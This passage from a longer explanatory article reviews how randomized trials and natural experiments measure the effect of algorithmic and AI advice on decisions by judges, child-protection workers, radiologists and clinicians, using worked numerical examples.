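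The most important difference is how strict each algorithm was. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended release for about 85% of defendants and judges released 83%. Angelova and colleagues removed this gap by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the tool and the judge at those different rates.

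An invented example shows how a tool can do better in one comparison and worse in the other. Of 1,000 defendants, 250 would commit a new crime if released.

| | Judge | Tool, at the judge's rate | Tool, at its own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants given cash bail | 250 | 250 | 360 |
| Of these, would commit a crime | 80 | 90 | 120 |
| Wrong releases | 170 | 160 | 130 |
| Needless cash bail | 170 | 160 | 240 |
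| All errors | 340 | 320 | 370 |
| Crime rate among those released | 22.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

The tool identifies dangerous people better than the judge does. But it recommends cash bail for 110 more people, 30 of whom would commit a crime, so following it prevents 30 wrong releases and adds 80 cases of needless cash bail. If the two errors count equally, extending cash bail to more people reduces total errors only when more than half of them would commit a crime.

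Dane County's tool may therefore have done worse than the judge because its recommendations were too strict. That strictness is partly a policy choice in the county's formula. An analyst could use the trial data to compare the tool and the judge at equal rates of cash bail, by treating the tool as recommending it only for the 25% of defendants with the highest scores. The result would almost certainly be inconclusive.

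If the judge and the tool release the same share of people, their two kinds of disagreement are equally common. Suppose the judge released 100 people whom the tool would detain, and detained 100 whom the tool would release. If 25 of the first 100 committed crimes, the tool would avoid 25 errors by detaining them but make 75 new ones by detaining the rest, a net increase of 50. How the second 100 would have behaved is unknown because the judge detained them, so the tool could make anywhere from 100 fewer errors to 100 more in that group. The total could be anything from 50 fewer errors to 150 more. With data from only one half of the trial, this range includes zero whatever share of the first 100 commit crimes. Data from the other half could narrow the range, but probably not enough to exclude zero.

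So the bounds supported a clear conclusion about needless cash bail in Dane County largely because the tool was much stricter than the judge. Angelova and colleagues could compare at equal rates because they had 62 judges, some more lenient than others. Ben-Michael and colleagues couldn't do this because, as they describe it, the same judge decided with and without the score.

A second difference is that the Dane County comparison depends on how much weight is given to the harm of needless detention. Angelova and colleagues don't need this weight, because both sides of their comparison detain the same number of people. In Dane County, the researchers tested many weights. Lower weights made the comparison unclear, but none of them favoured the tool.

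The tools may also differ in accuracy. Researchers could compare how well each one predicts misconduct among released defendants, although judges' choices about whom to release affect this measure. Danser and colleagues found weak predictions in Dane County, which would make an algorithm less likely to outperform people.

It is much harder to tell whether the Dane County judge was unusually good. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10% of their judges beat the algorithm, so one good judge elsewhere wouldn't contradict their result. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city also usually decided from a written report before seeing the defendant. In the Dane County hearing that Urban Milwaukee describes, the commissioner first heard a prosecutor's representative and a public defender argue over a $300 bond. The argument may have given him useful information, but we can't tell from either dataset how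 much it helped. The Access to Justice Lab is studying the same assessment in other places, which should at least show whether the Dane County results are typical.

### Fewer injuries without more agreement

Child-protection agencies receive reports of possible abuse or neglect, and their workers decide which ones to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave workers at a US agency access to an algorithm that predicts a child's risk, to support these decisions. The sample size was 4,681, according to a later abstract by Grimon and Mills.

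Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when workers had the algorithm. Harm fell most among disadvantaged groups, and the agency investigated fewer Black children. Hospital admissions are a good measure of harm here because the agency doesn't decide who goes to hospital. But serious injuries are rare, so a 29% fall may involve only a few dozen children, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

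The workers didn't achieve this by following the score more often. Workers without the tool already investigated high-risk families more than low-risk ones. *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making*, Grimon and Mills's halfway report, similarly found that workers were already sensitive to underlying risk. In an earlier version of the full study, workers with the tool became less likely to investigate families with high predicted risk and more likely to investigate families with low predicted risk, so an auditor who judged the tool by how often workers agreed with it would have called it a failure.

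One explanation from Grimon and Mills is that workers paid better attention to other information that the algorithm emphasized. For example, a high score might come mostly from years of earlier reports about a family. A worker who knows the score accounts for these might concentrate on the new allegation and find it minor. Another family might have a low score but a worrying new allegation, which the worker now has time to read closely.

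The agreement rate can also stay the same while decisions improve, because persuaded and reversed cases offset each other. Suppose workers would agree with the score on 700 of 1,000 reports without seeing it. When they see it, they switch to its recommendation in 50 cases where it is right and away from it in 50 where it is wrong. Agreement stays at 700, but 100 decisions are better.

The tool might also have helped without changing which families the agency investigated. A worker who saw the score might have given the investigator more useful notes or asked for a faster visit.

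Outcomes can also improve when decisions do follow the score. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report a randomized trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

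Later referrals are a weaker measure of harm than hospital admissions. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family that prompted the first report, so fewer people may have reason to report that family again. Fewer referrals may well mean the child is safer, but new harm in the foster home could also be going unreported. Hospital records for the same children would help distinguish between these two explanations.

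To learn why a score helped, an agency could add a third randomized group whose workers receive a reminder to reread the allegation but no score. If injuries fell as much in that group as in the group shown the score, the benefit would come from closer reading, and the agency could get it without an algorithm.

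## Trials that show or hide AI advice in medicine

The Dane County court decided each bail case once, either with the score or without it. Medical researchers can sometimes see both decisions, because a radiologist can read the same old X-ray once with an AI's prediction and once without it. They can also ask experts for the right diagnosis in every case, so they have an answer to compare against whatever the radiologist decided.

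### Radiologists who gained nothing from a good prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's health system. An AI called CheXpert, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions.

The researchers separately varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history, including the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray. Every radiologist worked under all four combinations, so differences in skill couldn't distort the comparison. Some radiologists never saw the same patient twice. Others assessed the same 60 patients in four sessions at least two weeks apart, under a different combination each time. A third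 group assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Five experienced chest specialists read every case with its history to establish the right answers. The researchers counted a condition as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%.

Seeing the AI's predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the history did help. A display effect of zero could mean that the predictions were poor, that radiologists ignored them, or that they used good predictions badly. The experiment can distinguish between these explanations:

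- The researchers scored the AI against the specialists in the same way as the radiologists. It did well, so the predictions weren't generally poor.
- The radiologists' probabilities moved towards the AI's when they could see it, so they weren't ignoring it.
- A radiologist's answer without the AI shows what she already knew about a case. The researchers estimated the best answer available from combining that knowledge with the AI's prediction, then compared it with the answer she gave when she saw both.

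The average effect of zero also combined gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's prediction was very confident and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were uncertain and reduced the accuracy of those who were confident. A radiologist who used the predictions correctly couldn't do worse on average with them, because she would ignore uninformative ones. The losses must therefore come from how radiologists used the predictions.

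### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues modelled these errors with a formula for the odds of a condition, which are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that he doesn't:

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without the AI)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely the AI is to make its prediction if the condition is present than if it is absent, given what the radiologist has already seen. For someone who combines all the evidence correctly, b and d are both 1.

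In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

Suppose that half of similar patients have pneumonia. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The AI also gives 70%, based on the same shadow. This adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 70%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies 7/3 by 7/3 and gets odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. If she recommends treatment only above 80%, she now recommends it only because she counted the shadow twice.

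Giving the AI half as much weight (b = 0.5) would bring her to 78%, so underweighting its advice would partly offset the error of treating it as independent evidence. Training her to trust the AI more, without explaining that its advice is based on the same shadow, would push her back above 80%. This fits the researchers' theoretical result that giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make its advice harmful, but treating that advice as independent evidence can.

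Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make the same errors when they combine the AI's prediction with their own assessment. If they combined the two correctly, many more cases would be suitable for a radiologist with AI help.

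The experiment measures radiologists' agreement with five specialists, not patients' health. The specialists had also read the history, so some of the history's apparent benefit could arise because the same notes swayed both them and the radiologists in the same direction. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and a newer system that could read the history itself would leave radiologists with less information to add that the system lacks.

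### A silent assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In January 2025 it gave half of these clinicians AI Consult, an assistant that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check a patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red pop-up warns of a possible serious error. The clinician must acknowledge the warning but can then leave the record unchanged.

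*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomized clinicians within each clinic. The assistant showed its advice to 57 of them and ran silently for the other 49, the control group. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

| Share of visits | Assistant visible | Assistant silent |
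|---|---|---|
| Final check red, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Final check red, after coaching began | 20% | 40% |
| First check red, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| First check red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |

After coaching began, 80% of visits in the visible group ended without a red warning, but the silent group shows that about 60% would have ended that way anyway.

The silent checks also helped managers during the study. In the first month, the two groups had similar rates of unresolved warnings, so managers could tell that clinicians weren't acting on the warnings they were shown. Penda then made the assistant faster, began coaching clinicians and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The two groups' rates diverged after these changes.

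Over time, clinicians with the assistant also triggered fewer warnings in the first place. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. This is plausible, but the assistant's warnings depend only on what the clinician types. Managers compared these clinicians on their red warnings, which gave them a reason to type more. By the end of the study, their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the control group. Some clinicians may have treated patients much as before but recorded the care better.

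In a stricter test, 108 independent physicians rated 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common, and treatment errors 13% less common, when clinicians had it. Those figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the assistant and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

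Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. This makes the estimates less precise but needn't favour either group. Longer notes might favour one group, because a physician who sees only the notes can't tell whether the clinician never asked a question or just didn't write down the answer. Ratings of the same kind of notes by GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, showed a larger fall in treatment errors, 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians whose notes are checked by a language model may learn to write notes that language models rate highly.

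The effect also includes the coaching. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% less common with the assistant, and the confidence interval was consistent with no effect. The 13% reduction comes from the later period, so it reflects the combined effect of introducing the assistant and working hard to get people to use it.

Silent warnings can make a tool look better than it is if analysts examine them only after something has gone wrong. In the control group, staff filed five patient safety reports, and in three of those cases the assistant had produced red warnings that might have prevented the problem. One of the three involved a young adult with chest pain who died. But about 40% of all visits in that group ended with a red warning, so warnings in three of five cases aren't surprising. The content of the warnings is better evidence because they concerned the right problem. In the fatal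 case, they recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

### Whether fewer errors helped patients

When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the assistant said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients responded.

A large difference in recovery was unlikely because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. The assistant reduced treatment errors by about 7 percentage points. If one in 14 of the prevented errors would have left a patient still unwell a week later, the share of patients not feeling better would fall by 0.5 points. Korom and colleagues found this difference, but the margin of error was about 0.8 points either way.

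Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (8%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

In a second trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use the usual record system with or without AI Consult. Penda added no incentives to use the tool this time. The trial used a stricter measure, with experts judging whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

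| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction of the difference probably changed because clinicians with and without the assistant saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the assistant and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, this imbalance distorts the raw comparison.

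Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the assistant prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is fair in terms of the number of patients helped, because failures were rare, but the trial doesn't exclude a large proportional reduction in failures. Neither Penda study shows whether fewer errors led to better health.

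There was some evidence of better decisions, which NIHR Birmingham BRC reported under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the assistant. But the researchers found no clear differences in particular decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics or whether adults with high blood pressure started treatment. Some of those comparisons involved few patients. Even so, the improvement is clearer in the experts' ratings than in what clinicians prescribed.

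Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri describes an infant with an abnormal heart sound whom she says she would have sent home without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart problem. Njeri is guessing what she would have decided, though she is well placed to do so. A trial that follows patients for 14 days could easily miss this kind of benefit, because a child with an undetected heart defect may seem well for much longer.

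### Four effects of repeated use

The second Penda trial began four days after the first study ended. Some of its control group may therefore have just spent weeks using the assistant, and if they had learned from it, the trial would understate the assistant's effect. Most research ignores this kind of problem. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined how behaviour changes with repeated use.

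The exact share is a little uncertain. An AI tool called Elicit screened the papers and made the first classifications. Wang then checked the classifications for the included trials and corrected 36 of them on this question.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects at a given point in time, each of which compares average outcomes under two histories of exposure:

- The global effect compares people who have always seen the advice with people who have never seen it.
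- The immediate effect compares people who see the advice for the first time now with people who have never seen it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have always seen the advice with people who see it for the first time now.
- The skilling effect compares people who saw the advice until now, but have just lost it, with people who have never seen it.

In this invented example, four groups of doctors decide similar cases on their hundredth day.

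| Before day 100 | On day 100 | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the advice | Hidden | 80 |
| Never saw the advice | Shown | 85 |
| Always saw the advice | Shown | 77 |
| Always saw the advice | Hidden | 74 |

The immediate effect is 85 − 80, or a gain of 5. The habituation effect is 77 − 85, a loss of 8. Adding them gives the global effect, because the doctors who see the advice for the first time cancel out:

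global effect = (85 − 80) + (77 − 85) = 77 − 80 = −3

On the first day nobody has any experience of the tool, so the global and immediate effects are the same. If both were 5 that day and the global effect fell steadily to −3 by day 100, a trial that averaged all 100 days would report a gain of 1, and the hospital might keep a tool that was by then making decisions worse.

Habituation can reduce a tool's benefit by making doctors trust it too much or stop paying attention to it. If doctors in the example simply ignored the advice, they would return to 80 correct decisions. Their fall to 77 suggests that they have begun to accept bad advice or lost some of their own skill. The skilling effect, 74 − 80, points to lost skill, since these doctors do worse than colleagues who never had the tool.

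A global effect can also change without any habituation. For example, if doctors improve with practice without seeing the advice, they make fewer mistakes for it to correct, so its effect can shrink even for doctors seeing it for the first time.

In Penda's 2025 results, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% later. Habituation may have contributed, but Penda was also improving the assistant and coaching its users during that time. To isolate the effect of habituation, Penda would have needed to give some clinicians the same improved assistant and coaching for the first time in the later period.

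The fall in first-check warnings doesn't show that the clinicians got better at working without the assistant, because they still had it and knew it would check their work. Penda would have had to turn it off for some of them to test that.

### Randomizing cases when doctors adapt

Of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, 189 randomized the decision-makers and 52 randomized individual decisions, as the hospital did in the thousand-patient example. Randomizing decisions requires fewer doctors, because each doctor's decisions with the advice can be compared with her own decisions without it. But a doctor who sees the advice for half her patients gets half as much exposure to it as she would in everyday use, and may respond to it differently.

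Raji and Liu (2025) described how an experiment's design can combine with people's biases and earlier exposure to give a misleading average effect. Wang and Baiocchi build on their work with simple models of how doctors change. In one, doctors develop automation bias, agreeing with the algorithm more often the more they see it. In another, they develop alert fatigue and agree less often after each mistake they see it make.

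The example below applies both models to a yes-or-no decision. The algorithm is right 80% of the time, and doctors agree with it in 60% of cases when its advice is hidden. They can't tell good advice from bad, so they are equally likely to agree with either. The figures describe doctors who have used the tool for a long time.

| Where the advice is visible | Agreement | Correct decisions | Gain over hidden advice |
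|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, shown in half of cases | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Automation bias, shown in every case | 90% | 74% | 18 points |
| Alert fatigue, shown in half of cases | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Alert fatigue, shown in every case | 70% | 62% | 6 points |

With the advice hidden, doctors are right in 56% of cases. Their decisions match correct advice in 48% of cases (0.6 × 0.8) and differ from wrong advice in 8% (0.4 × 0.2). The other rows use the same calculation.

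A trial that randomized cases would measure a gain of 12 points in both hospitals. After full deployment, one hospital would gain 18 points and the other 6. Running the trial for longer wouldn't reveal this difference, because doctors would still see the advice for only half their patients.

Automation bias helps here only because these doctors judge the advice so poorly. If doctors were usually right on their own and increasingly accepted the tool's mistakes, full deployment could do more harm than expected from the trial.

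The example also assumes that seeing the advice in some cases doesn't affect a doctor's decisions when it is hidden, though she may carry over what she has learned from the tool, as the Dane County judge could. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians instead of patients because clinicians couldn't realistically switch between the two conditions without one influencing the other.

Even when a trial randomizes clinicians, the AI can affect the control group because colleagues talk to each other. One clinician in the 2025 Penda study thought that better notes among users of the assistant had produced a "ripple effect" on colleagues without it. A configuration error in the second trial also briefly gave some of the control group access. Randomizing whole clinics would avoid most of these problems but require many clinics.

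Agarwal and colleagues gave each radiologist cases with and without the AI, so their experiment could have had this problem. They found no evidence that the order of conditions affected accuracy. Radiologists moved towards an AI prediction when they could see it, but not when they had only seen it in an earlier session. These results are reassuring for a few sessions, but habits may take months of daily work to form.

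### Starting and stopping at different times

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. It randomly assigns some clinicians to see the advice throughout and others never to see it. The rest either gain or lose access to it partway through, at different times.

In the third month of such a trial, comparing clinicians who have just gained the advice with those who haven't yet seen it gives the immediate effect. Comparing clinicians who have just lost the advice with those who haven't yet seen it gives the skilling effect. Data from clinicians who have had the advice since the beginning are used to estimate the global and habituation effects.

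This design leaves fewer clinicians for each comparison. With 100 clinicians and five periods, Wang and Baiocchi's allocation formula leaves about 12 who have always seen the advice by the final period and 15 who never have. An ordinary trial would have 50 in each group, which would roughly halve the margin of error for the global effect.

Their simulations compare the start-and-stop design with randomizing cases, using a measure that combines bias and random error. When automation bias from long use raised agreement by up to 20 percentage points, the start-and-stop design was more accurate in trials with more than about 175 decision-makers. When the rise was only 5 points, that threshold was about 3,700. With alert fatigue, it was about 5,800 even for the strongest effect tested. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

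For most hospitals, the new design would give a less accurate estimate of the global effect than randomizing cases, even though it removes the bias. An ordinary trial that randomizes clinicians also avoids this bias and is more precise than the new design. The reason to stagger the starts and stops is to learn about the other three effects, which the simpler designs can't measure without further assumptions.

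The skilling effect matters most to people who worry that AI will erode professional skills. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and others raised this concern about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. They looked at how well doctors detect abnormalities without AI after working with it.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that exposure to AI caused any change. Doctors might find fewer abnormalities after a hospital introduces AI because they have lost skill, or because their patients are healthier or their schedules are busier. If doctors could choose when to use the AI, they might save it for the harder examinations, which would change the mix of cases they handled alone. Wang and Baiocchi cite the study but describe the evidence for deskilling as "nascent".

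A hospital could test for lost skill by turning the AI off for randomly chosen doctors and comparing them with colleagues who have never used it. It would have to do this before everyone has used the AI.

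## Experiments that change what the advice says

Showing a tool to some doctors and hiding it from others doesn't reveal how they would have reacted to different advice. A fixed algorithm always gives the same advice on the same case, so comparing its right advice with its wrong advice also means comparing different cases. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer more often when it was right. This may be because people can recognize bad advice, or because the AI was right mainly on cases where they felt unsure and would have accepted almost any suggestion.

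*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a small trial from January 2021 in which 11 physicians read 16 written cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and another 11 read the same cases without it. The list included the right diagnosis in eight cases and omitted it in the other eight. Comparing the two groups gives the effect of a good list on the first eight cases and of a bad list on the others, but it can't show what a bad list would have done in the first eight.

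Researchers can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the case by giving different people different advice about the same patient. Kentucky's legislature did something similar when it added a recommendation to an existing score, but experimenters can also deliberately give wrong advice.

### Right and wrong antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for five invented patients. Each clinician made 5 choices without advice and 12 with it, in random order. The patients reappeared with new names and ages. The researchers made up the recommendations, eight right and four wrong, and told the clinicians that each came from a different machine-learning model.

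Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. The right recommendation was the top-rated drug, and the wrong one was the lowest-rated.

| Recommendation | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |

Right advice raised the average score by 0.027 and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058. If q is the share of recommendations that are right, then

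display effect = q × 0.027 − (1 − q) × 0.058

This is zero when q = 0.058 ÷ (0.027 + 0.058), or about 68%. A tool that was right 80% of the time would raise the average score by 0.010, while one that was right less than 68% of the time would lower it.

The invented tool was right two-thirds of the time, almost exactly the share at which the gains from correct advice offset the losses from wrong advice. Clinicians therefore averaged 0.356 with its advice and 0.357 without it, and a trial that only showed or hid the advice would have found no effect. The tool alone would have scored 0.667, so clinicians would have nearly doubled their scores by always following it.

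The 68% is imprecise because the gain from right advice could be due to chance. Even if the loss is exactly 0.058, the break-even share could be as low as about half. If the true gain is zero, the advice would have to be right every time to break even.

Some of the clinicians may not have tried very hard. Jacobs and colleagues recruited them over two days through social media and gave each a $20 gift card. A fifth claimed to be extremely familiar with machine learning, and clinicians who claimed more familiarity tended to choose worse drugs.

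A hospital also couldn't apply the 68% directly to a real tool. In the experiment, right and wrong advice covered the same five patients, but a real tool makes more of its mistakes on some kinds of patients than on others. If doctors would have made mistakes on those patients anyway, bad advice does less harm and the break-even share is lower.

The calculation also assumes that people react to the same advice in the same way however good the tool is. But in Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters given a better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those given a worse one. Clinicians who learned that a tool was right 95% of the time might likewise check it less, so each of its mistakes would do more damage. Jacobs and colleagues gave every recommendation a different supposed source, which kept clinicians from learning how reliable the advice was.

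More recent evidence also suggests that no single break-even share applies everywhere. In the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, most of the recommendations were poor, yet physicians who saw them did no worse than those without advice. Those shown recommendations could choose a treatment close to the recommended one, which wasn't possible in the antidepressant experiment because each drug either matched the recommendation or didn't.

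### Biased predictions and their explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of error. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician was assigned two written cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw images meant to explain the predictions.

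Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without explanations, the harm from the biased model (11.3 points) was about four times the benefit from the standard one (2.9 points). These figures can't be used to calculate how often advice must be right for the benefit to offset the harm, because the standard model also makes mistakes. According to The Hospitalist, the cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have slightly distorted the comparisons with the baseline.

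Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have. Explanations hardly helped, although the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes them as plainly revealing the problem. Accuracy with the biased model was 2.3 points higher with explanations than without (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

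Researchers can also change the explanation and leave the advice alone. In a 2026 study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose doses for 10 cases, first alone, then with an AI's suggested dose, and finally with that dose and a faulty explanation. The researchers had shuffled the reasons in the explanations and didn't tell the clinicians. Keeping the suggested dose fixed is a good way to isolate the explanation's effect. But the clinicians had already answered each case twice before seeing the explanation, so they may have stuck to an earlier answer.

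The wording of advice can matter too. A system can tell someone to call the police, or it can only state that it has detected a risk of violence. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) compared biased advice worded as an order with the same kind of advice worded as a description. The advice swayed people's decisions only when it was worded as an order.

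### Scores that were wrong by accident

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once gave child-protection workers wrong scores for real families, which nobody could do deliberately. The county's hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 and needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk cases. The fault made some database queries return zero when a family did have a record, so the system miscalculated some scores.

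De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones that workers had seen.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown as needing approval to dismiss | 66% |
| Shown as needing approval only because of an error | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Other cases shown a score of 11–15 | about 30% |

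When the displayed score was too low, workers investigated about twice as often as in other cases with the same displayed score, so they weren't following it blindly. Investigators opened a case or provided services for more than half of the visited families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

However, these comparisons keep the displayed score the same and vary the family. They show that workers used other information, but workers might have done so without noticing any error. Measuring the displayed score's influence requires comparing families with the same correct score but different displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for families whose correct score should have triggered the approval rule. Workers investigated about the same share of these families whatever the displayed score, which suggests that a wrongly low score did little harm.

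Yet workers investigated 71% of these families after the tool arrived, up from 58% before, so the tool does seem to have influenced decisions. One possible explanation for these conflicting results is that the families with wrong scores were unusual. The faulty queries could only affect families who had something on record, and a long record may itself have prompted an investigation.

Some differences between the two scores also arose because facts, such as who the suspected abuser was, changed between the call and the recalculation. If an investigation revealed those facts, the recalculated score would match the worker's decision better than any score available at the time could have. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the faulty queries.

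Unlike many users of AI, the workers could also look up the correct information in the county's records. They would find it much harder to spot a wrong score if the error came from the records themselves.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used calculation errors in the recommended sentences that Maryland court staff work out on worksheets. They found errors in 10% of the recommendations, so two offenders with the same crime and record could have different recommended sentences. The errors had no detectable effect on sentences for property crimes, which judges see often. Recommendations, whether right or wrong, had more influence for rarer crimes with more complicated sentencing rules.

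According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges were more likely to accept an error that made the recommended sentence for a violent crime too short than one that made it too long. An analyst who averaged both kinds of error could miss this difference. In their 2011 working paper, Bushway and colleagues also report tentative signs that parole boards later offset the recommendations' remaining influence. If so, a wrong recommendation could change the sentence a judge announced but have little effect on the time an offender served.

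### Written cases and real ones

Wrong advice misled the clinicians in the written cases, but it had much less effect on the Allegheny workers. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people may respond differently to an invented call than to a real allegation of child abuse. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because most of the Allegheny scores were correct or nearly so, while Jacobs and colleagues recommended the worst drug on the list. The workers also had other records to check and years of practice without a score.

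Real stakes could make people follow advice more, as they seem to have done for the bail judges facing re-election. But Cowgill's recruiters usually agreed with an algorithm when nothing depended on their answer.

Researchers could test this directly in Allegheny County by giving workers written versions of the old calls, with either the score originally displayed or the correct one, and excluding any calls a worker had handled before. If wrong scores strongly influenced decisions on the written calls but not on the original ones, written cases would be a poor guide to this kind of work. None of these studies made this comparison.

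### Changing the advice in real cases

Researchers can ethically randomize advice about real patients or defendants only where neither option is clearly better. For example, if a tool rates two antidepressants, sertraline and escitalopram, as equally good for a group of patients, a hospital could have it recommend one at random. Doctors would still choose freely between the two.

| Recommended drug | Received sertraline | Recovered |
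|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 60% | 51% |
| Escitalopram | 40% | 50% |

The recommendation changes the drug for 20% of patients and the recovery rate by 1 percentage point. Dividing 0.01 by 0.20 gives 0.05, so the recovery rate is 5 percentage points higher on sertraline among patients whose doctor prescribes whichever drug the tool recommends. As before, this assumes that no doctor reacts against the advice.

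Unlike showing or hiding advice, this design gives doctors in both groups a recommendation. If seeing one makes them spend longer with a patient, that happens in both groups and cancels out, so it can't distort the ratio as it did in the thousand-patient example. But the design needs many patients when the two options are nearly equal. The hospital would need about 39,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference.

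A court could similarly randomize the recommendation for defendants just above and just below a cut-off, where a small change in the score would reverse the advice anyway. But neither design can measure the harm from clearly wrong advice, because both use only cases in which no option is clearly wrong. Researchers have to rely on written cases and accidents to measure that harm.

### Randomness that a system already has

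Chatbots and many recommendation systems vary their output even when no one is running an experiment. Two people who ask a language model the same question may get different answers because the model picks its words partly at random. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show how to use this randomness by treating each interaction with such a system as a "micro experiment" with one participant, who saw one response but could have seen another.

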